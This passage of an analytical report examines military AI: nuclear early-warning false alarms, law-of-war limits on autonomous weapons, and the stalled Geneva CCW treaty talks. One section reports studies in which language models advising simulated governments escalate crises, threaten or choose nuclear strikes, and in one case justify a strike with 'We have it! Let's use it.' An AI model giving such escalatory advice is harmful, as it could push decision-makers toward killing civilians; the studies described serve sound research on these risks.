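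A disarming strike, however, has to destroy every launcher, which is much harder than finding a few trucks. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of destroying them all. There is a 64% chance that at least one launcher survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. Even with Maven and control of the air, American forces did not stop Iran from striking them.

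This gives the attacker a good reason to hold back, but it may not reassure the country under threat. A one-in-three chance of losing everything is frightening, and the country can't observe how good its rival's software is. The country can reduce the danger without AI, for example by strengthening its missile silos, as the Tsinghua report suggests.

### Spread to armed groups

Software is easier to copy than a missile. An armed group could combine a downloaded AI model with commercial drones to plan attacks, choose routes or recognise targets. If this made an attack more damaging, it could draw in states, particularly if the victim blames a neighbouring government for sheltering or supplying the group.

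Robin Geiss, the head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that armed groups already use AI for operational planning, execution and logistics, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR has started an initiative on the problem. Geiss's statement is evidence that military AI has begun to spread to armed groups, but the article gives no cases or numbers, so it doesn't show whether AI has made these groups more dangerous.

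AI may well help armed groups less than it helps states. Maven relies on satellites, intercepted communications and a large staff, which a group can't get by downloading a model. Armed groups also need explosives, money and recruits, and governments can use AI to look for all three. Guidance software for small drones is the more immediate worry because it needs much less support and, as in Ukraine, makes jamming less useful as a defence.

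### How a false alarm could reach the person who decides

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements do not rule out AI in the systems that inform those decisions. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) notes that AI already contributes to nuclear command indirectly, through intelligence gathering, data processing and target identification. Saalman lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the systems that seem to use AI, although much of the evidence comes from technical journals, media and industry reports.

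In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system showed five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov expected a real first strike to involve many more, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. The satellites had registered unusual sunlight around clouds as missiles. Petrov later received a reprimand for not following protocol.

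Chatham House credits Petrov with saving the world from nuclear escalation. Dan Smith, a former director of SIPRI, is more cautious, writing in a passage quoted by Asianet Newsable that Petrov's superiors "might have decided upon retaliation" but that there is no certainty either way. Petrov could not order a launch himself, but he used knowledge that was not on the screen to keep a false report from reaching the people who could.

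As with target lists, how far to trust an alarm depends on the base rate, which here is the chance of an attack on a given day. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a hundred, about 99% are real. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm when they already expect an attack. AI could affect both the alarm and that expectation, since one program may interpret the satellite data after another has spent the week producing higher and higher estimates of the risk of war.

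Now suppose an AI system combines the satellite and radar data and reports an attack with 97% confidence. The president still decides whether to launch, but has only minutes and can't easily find out whether the figure comes from two independent sensors or one error that affected both. The experiments on automation bias suggest that officers in Petrov's position may also hesitate to overrule a system that has been right for years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, therefore argues that human control of the final decision may not be enough, and that decision-makers need tools to assess the AI's conclusions.

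AI might also have prevented the 1983 alarm. A program that compared the satellite signal with the position of the sun, the clouds and the radar data could have rejected the alarm before Petrov saw it. Saalman cites a Chinese academic who argued in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgements by making early warning more reliable. This is plausible for known causes of error, but it is harder to be confident about unknown ones, because engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train or test on and must use simulations. Adjusting the software to give fewer false alarms can also make it miss real attacks. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (SIPRI, 2025) warns of both errors.

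### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested one part of this problem by asking language models what a government should do in a crisis. The best-known early experiment is in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an untuned version of GPT-4) in three starting situations, with ten runs each.

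More severe actions scored higher, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none reduced tension significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of its actions. The untuned GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7%. It once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The tuned GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

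These models are now obsolete, and the experiment had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In its war game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games per set-up.

The models' choices were closer to the experts' than Rivera's experiment might suggest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. The simulated discussions contained little disagreement. Describing every team member as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made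 no significant difference to the outcome, so the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The program sometimes replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that side that the change was an accident.

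At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

All-out nuclear war was rarer. It occurred three times, but only once because a model, Gemini, chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. The game's setup may also explain some of the other aggression. Some leaders had a risk-tolerant personality, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Each deadline also came with its own story, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

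The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put multiple-choice questions to eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time but threatened it in 8% to 22% of answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

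The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses to launch a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country that could win at once with a nuclear strike and face no retaliation, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the nine models chose to launch in most runs regardless of language.

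It makes little sense to quote a single rate at which AI chooses nuclear weapons, because GPT-5.2's rate varied widely across these three 2026 studies. The model launched in every English run of Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games against itself and the other players in Payne's study, and chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions. Launching was the winning move under Touchent's rules, while Jensen's questions had no winner.

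Users may be able to make models more cautious by changing their instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes in ten runs. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model in one scenario, and tension still rose during the game. A commander can also change the instructions just as easily to get more aggressive options.

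### What simulated play says about real governments

The experiments show how particular models respond to particular instructions, and can show whether a model gives inconsistent advice, reacts badly to a deadline or treats a nuclear threat as routine. A defence ministry should want to know this before it buys the software. Researchers can also repeat simulations thousands of times, which is impossible with ministers and generals.

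These games can't measure how likely a government is to go to war. Real leaders answer to voters, parties or generals, and they and their families could die in the war they start. Experts in a wargame know that nobody will die, so even Lamparth's comparison with humans has this weakness. Real leaders can also ask for more information, consult allies or send a private message, but Jensen's multiple-choice format left out those options. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. There is also no real record to check the games against, since no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

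A model's bad advice could cause a war only if staff asked for it and passed it on, and a leader followed it. The wargames test only the advice, and the experiments on automation bias did not involve heads of government. Given how Maven uses language models, a more likely problem is a summary that makes an opponent look more threatening than the evidence justifies. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete systems officials would use, including their instructions, documents and tools, because these systems may behave differently from the models alone.

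## Is the existing law of war enough?

States agree that the law of war applies to AI. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2024) affirmed that international humanitarian law, human rights law and criminal law all apply to autonomous weapons. States disagree about whether those rules are specific enough for weapons that select their own targets.

Two examples help show what the rules require. One is a loitering munition, roughly like Israel's Harpy, that circles over a region for several hours and dives on any signal matching an enemy air-defence radar. The other is Lavender as Israeli officers described it, a system that scored people in Gaza. Israel disputes their account.

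### Distinction

An attacker may target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature. A hotel can be a target while troops are sleeping in it, but not after they leave.

The radar-hunting munition does fairly well under this rule, because an air-defence radar will still be military three hours after launch. But the user has to know what else in the area gives off similar signals. In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argues that activating a weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. If the munition instead looked for a model of pickup truck that soldiers had taken over, it could also hit families fleeing in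 the same model.

Recognising lawful human targets is harder. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief if the motive is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal profit. A sensor can't measure motive, and it may also fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it.

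Lavender has a similar problem, even though an officer approves each name. A high score means that someone's data resemble those of known members of an armed group, which doesn't prove that the person is a fighter. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains most of these rules, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't define how much doubt triggers this rule, so it doesn't settle whether an officer may rely on a list that is wrong one time in ten. But an officer who checks only that the target is male has done little to reduce the doubt.

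### Proportionality

An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker makes this comparison before attacking and must include foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power.

The user of the radar-hunting munition can't make this comparison for a particular strike because they don't know where or when it will happen. Suppose the radar is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are in open country, while a strike at the tenth, beside a block of flats, would probably kill 30 people. The average toll is three deaths, which a commander might accept. But in the ICRC's view every possible strike must be lawful, so if 30 deaths would be excessive, the commander has to keep the munition away from the flats.

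This depends partly on what counts as one attack. The United States and several of its allies measure the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this approach for linked strikes, such as those against a single air-defence network, but still wants a judgement about each strike.

The dispute over Lavender is about how officers weighed civilian harm against military advantage. According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, the rules in Gaza allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas target. The Israeli military says it assesses each target individually. A fixed allowance, if officers did apply one, would not satisfy the proportionality rule, because the advantage of killing one junior fighter may be slight.

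### Precautions in attack

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

Nobody can call off a munition that has no radio link, so the most important precaution is the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that commanders may have to use a different weapon if it would let an operator watch the target and abort the attack. This argument is weaker where jamming would cut the link anyway, as often happens in Ukraine.

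With Lavender, a check longer than the reported 20 seconds was probably feasible for most individual strikes on people at home. Checking tens of thousands of names that carefully may not have been feasible at the pace the army wanted, but the army chose that pace. AI can also make more precautions feasible. If software can compare an old database entry with a new satellite image in minutes, commanders can't easily claim they had no time to check.

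### Reviewing weapons that keep changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China, Britain, France and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India are not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them.

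The United States carries out reviews under its own policy. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) called them "a good practice" and recommended reviewing a weapon again when engineers modify it. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely know what the reviewers tested. It's also unclear whether decision-support software counts as a "means or method of warfare" and therefore needs a review.

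A rifle that passes legal review will work much the same way ten years later, but software may not. Training a program on more pictures of camouflaged tanks could make it better at finding them but worse at telling tanks from tractors. The ICRC says that any change affecting how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review.

Repeating the tests takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, since a system with an error rate of one in 1,000 would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). The trials also have to resemble the battlefield. If the software changes every month, testers have to repeat the trials each time or show that the change didn't affect targeting.

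A weapon that keeps learning after activation is a more serious problem, because the version that fires is not the version that the lawyers reviewed. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It takes a similar view of complex swarms that use machine learning, partly because users could predict their behaviour only as a set of probabilities. But that reason would also rule out artillery, whose shells scatter, and gunners can use artillery lawfully if they know the spread and it is small enough for the target. A reviewer needs a reliable limit on the weapon's errors. Armed forces can make that limit easier to establish by freezing the software before each mission, though it will then adapt more slowly to the enemy's countermeasures.

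### The case that existing law is enough

The United States set out this case in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argues that the law of war places duties on people, not machines, so a weapon doesn't have to be able to assess proportionality if its commander does and uses the weapon only where it is reliable enough. Armed forces have used weapons this way for decades, including Phalanx, a short-range gun, and Aegis, a naval air-defence system.

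The submission also warns that new bans could harm civilians. If a "smart" weapon kills fewer bystanders than the unguided weapon it replaces, a treaty that delays it will lead to more deaths. A single standard of control would also not suit both a ship's gun, which has seconds to stop a missile, and a drone over a city.

The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". An operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. The officers described much the same thing with Lavender, so a treaty that only required a person to approve each strike would have changed little there.

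The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom have proposed draft articles that explain how existing law applies. The articles would let combatants rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful could depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is.

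These are sensible tests, but each army would largely apply them to itself, often in secret. The Lieber Institute article argues that flexible judgement can quickly become a formality when software produces targets faster than people can assess them.

### The case for new law

The ICRC agrees that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons. It argues for a treaty mainly because states draw different limits from the same rules. The United States sees nothing in the law that prohibits weapons from selecting targets, while the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which forces could use such weapons against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A specific rule would settle the matter before companies build the weapons.

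States have made treaties on specific weapons before. They restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, then most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because the restrictions had not protected civilians well enough. In 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia.

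Another argument is that machines should not reduce people to data and then kill them. The ICRC (2022) objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". An essay on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), adds that the main victims will be the people least able to develop such weapons or defend against them.

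This objection applies even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. But the law of war has never required attackers to consider each victim as an individual. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner has at least decided that the people in the trench are soldiers, whereas a drone searching for human shapes may strike someone whom no human has judged to be a soldier. That is a serious moral reason for a new rule, but it doesn't show that existing law already contains one.

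### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that no one could fairly be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons. The programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes the related claim that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

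Criminal law does leave a gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it will kill civilians can be guilty under these rules, but one who took reasonable care before an unforeseeable malfunction is probably not guilty of any crime.

The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't close this gap. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. A machine can't have criminal intent, so when it malfunctions, there may be no underlying crime for the commander to be responsible for.

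But human mistakes leave the same gap. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew misidentified the building. The United States disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The Minab school strike could also end without criminal charges if investigators attribute it to old records and misplaced trust in software.

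AI may widen the gap by dividing responsibility for one error among more people. In a case like Minab, the analysts, database engineers, officers and software company can each blame someone else.

State responsibility covers more cases than individual criminal responsibility because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claimant doesn't have to prove that a particular person committed a crime. After the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

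A state is responsible only if it broke a rule, and an honest mistake made after every feasible precaution may not break one. The victims' government also needs evidence, which the attacking army usually holds, and a court with jurisdiction. In their joint appeal of August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned of a world in which responsibility "becomes harder to establish". Their warning is better supported than the claim that nobody would be responsible.

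The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft from the Geneva talks, stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This is right in principle but won't help an investigator find out what happened. Compulsory records of what the system detected and which software version was running would be more useful.

### What the ICRC wants to prohibit and restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty that would:

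- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons that people design or use to target humans directly;
- restrict all others to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on the area, duration and number of strikes. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, or it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

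Under these rules, an army could use the radar-hunting munition over an empty stretch of the front but not over a city. It could not use a gun that automatically fires at anyone inside a fenced border strip, because even if no civilians could enter, a wounded or surrendering soldier might trigger it.

The proposal would not cover Lavender or Maven, because the ICRC's paper leaves out decision-support systems. A treaty based on it would therefore do little about the kinds of failure reported in Gaza and Minab. The duty to verify targets already applies in such cases, and the more pressing problem is getting armies to comply with it.

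The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Guterres has repeatedly called for a two-tier treaty. The American draft articles also have two tiers, but their prohibitions cover weapons that existing law already rules out, such as those designed to target civilians. Governments can therefore support "two tiers" while disagreeing about whether autonomous weapons may target soldiers.

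In August 2026 the ICRC endorsed the expert group's draft as a basis for treaty negotiations but called for two additions. One would prohibit weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, in wording similar to the mine ban's. The other would restore an earlier limit to targets that are military by nature. In January, Human Rights Watch had complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that most of the draft prohibitions merely repeated existing law.

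On 18 November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later, Spoljaric repeated the demand for human control in a speech to the Security Council (ICRC, 2026).

At the Geneva talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The United States rejects that wording, and its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that fixed standards would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who face no such limits. Russia also says that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

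The dispute over targeting people is partly about what machines can do. If a weapon could reliably recognise surrender and injury in battle, the ICRC's legal case for a complete ban would be weaker, though the moral objection would remain. States that oppose the ban could strengthen their case by publishing tests of how well their systems do this.

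## Why have the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on them. Any of the 128 parties can block a decision, and a few, including Russia and the United States, don't want binding rules. Most of the others say they do. The parties have therefore adopted a series of texts that everyone could accept because they left open whether there should be binding rules.

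### From informal meetings to eleven principles

In November 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch records three such meetings, one a year from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. As SIPRI explains, every party to the convention can take part in the group, not just a small panel of specialists, so it has much the same members and disagreements as the CCW itself.

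In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. States should also review new weapons and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, without holding back peaceful technology. No government had to give up a weapon or change how it used one, which helps explain why they all agreed.

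The group's next, harder task was to recommend a "normative and operational framework", meaning rules and practical measures, to the review conference of December 2021. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the members could not agree on a report, so the discussions are recorded only in a summary by the chair, which commits no government to anything.

### The 2023 mandate and the September 2026 text

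In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This required only the components of a text, not a full draft, and the instrument could be a treaty, a declaration or a handbook of good practice. The wording left Austria free to regard the work as preparation for a treaty and Russia free to reject that view.

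The Netherlands Permanent Representation's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate, and that the parties wanted it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group took the full three years. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones, using a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

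The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets a government concede one point in return for another. It also means that a paragraph everyone has accepted for a year can be dropped on the last day.

The proposed limits on unpredictable weapons show how this worked. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, some participants complained in January 2026 that the new draft left out previously agreed language on predictability and reliability. The ICRC later wrote that a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support, but it never reached the final text. The chair described the remaining provision as a requirement that people be able to understand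 a weapon's use and expected effects.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The following week, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The head of Stop Killer Robots blamed the United States, Russia and their allies in an AFP report, which Geo News published as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

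The adopted text still has some practical content. States should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. People should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should also take measures against biased data and automation bias.

### What the definition includes and excludes

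The September definition covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the time of the attack, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

The radar-hunting munition is therefore covered, but a cruise missile flying to a building that an officer has chosen is not. Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on a marked target are not covered either, as is also the case under the ICRC's definition. Nor is Maven, as long as a person chooses each target and orders each strike.

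Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose an operator tells a drone to wait above a tunnel and destroy a particular truck when it comes out. The operator has chosen the target, but the drone determines when to strike. If the exclusion requires a person to decide both, the drone is an autonomous weapon. A government that wanted to keep the drone outside the definition could reply that the operator also chose the time by telling it to strike when the truck came out.

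The definition also requires loss of life, but a ship's gun can shoot down either an unmanned missile or an aircraft with a crew. Delegates will have to decide whether the definition depends on what a weapon can do or on what it does in a particular attack.

The definition determines which weapons the other paragraphs apply to, but does not make those weapons illegal. Agreeing on it took so long partly because delegates had to discuss it without knowing what the rules would be. A government with many automated air defences can accept a broad definition if the rules are mild, but will want a narrow one if they include bans. The United States said in September that a definition had "long eluded" the group, partly because it had to avoid including too much or too little, and praised the result as flexible.

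### How vague wording made agreement possible

The dispute over human control shows how the group reached agreement on the rest. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that, at an earlier session, the United States objected to building the text around a concept that each state might apply according to its own policies. Austria answered that control was not "too far away" from existing law and that a new technology justified a new concept anyway.

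The September text combines both sides' terms in the phrase "control and human judgment". Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. An army whose operators watch every strike satisfies this wording, but one that sets the area and duration of a mission and then releases the weapon could say that it exercises control indirectly.

Delegations also disagreed about what they had adopted. France told the preparatory meeting that the report contained "clear prohibitions" and confirmed the two-tier approach. The ICRC found that the group had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles. Both descriptions can be defended, because a text can list attacks that are already illegal without adding any new prohibitions.

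Wording that governments can interpret differently can be useful. Governments that had argued over definitions for a decade now have one document to amend, and a state that ignores its own commitment to limit an operation's area and duration will have to explain why. But the disagreement returns as soon as anyone proposes making the text binding, because each government then has to ask which interpretation a court or an opponent would hold it to.

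### The rival plans for November 2026

The parties brought incompatible plans to the Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year, and argued that delegates should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of discussing them again. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject, proposed allowing two years. The United States proposed a five-year process with a non-binding result.

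| Plan | What the group would produce | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

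The American working paper of 4 November argued that governments could put a non-binding document into effect without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed has some merit, since a protocol can take years to enter into force, but the American timetable weakens it. The first version would not have been ready until the end of 2029, two years after the seven states wanted a finished draft protocol.

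Russia went further and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". It told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive bans and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It also called the CCW the best possible platform and said taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Together, these positions would leave nowhere to negotiate a treaty.

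Britain, France and Germany did not all take the same position. France and Germany were among 44 delegations, including Brazil, that declared in a joint working paper (United Nations, 2025) that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Britain did not join them. In September 2026 France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Britain asked for a mandate with "broad support" that preserved the agreement just reached, and did not say whether it should lead to a treaty. France's flexibility probably reassured Russia, because it meant that the group would keep its mandate even if Russia refused a mandate to negotiate.

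India wanted the group to have enough time to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies. China supported the development of rules within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all.

### What a single objection can block

Consensus gives each party a veto over both the subject of a meeting and the arrangements for holding it. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. With majority voting, the same proposal would almost always pass.

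In practice, governments don't decide independently of one another. Most will keep quiet rather than be the only one to object, so consensus often works well on matters that no powerful state cares about. But a state willing to object alone can block almost any proposal.

In November 2025 the annual meeting of the parties, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, Uganda's Arthur Kafeero had become president on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the meeting's report, which set the dates for 2026.

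A year later, the dispute was about when and how observers could speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Russia refused to accept the agendas of two smaller meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under Russia's terms, the whole segment would have to stop if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition.

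Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers could say (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The United States, which usually sides with Russia in the argument about a treaty, also objected. Neither meeting adopted an agenda. On 16 November, Russia also blocked the agenda of the review conference, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

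The parties continued their talks in private and could still adopt a mandate on autonomous weapons at the end of the week, since no one objected to that. But they never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a review conference. A dispute over the EU's speaking time therefore prevented them from reviewing the rules on mines and incendiary weapons, which were unrelated to the dispute or to AI. The next review conference is due in 2031.

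### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed.

By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark words that delegations have not accepted. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol. The next version was an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without the presumption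 that it would be a protocol.

At about two in the morning, the proposal on screen was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The conference ended shortly before five.

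Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the account rests partly on what delegates said in the corridors. However, the adopted mandate is consistent with the account, since it does not include the word "negotiate".

Reports differ on who was to blame. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) singles out the United States among the opponents. The final document names no one. Both accounts can be true, because the United States had opposed a binding result in writing before the conference and Russia raised the last objections to the wording. Because of Russia's stand, the United States did not have to show whether it would have blocked a treaty mandate by itself.

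A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can produce a binding treaty, as it did after the UN General Assembly, on a proposal by Russia, set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, so the missing word "protocol" matters more than the change of verb.

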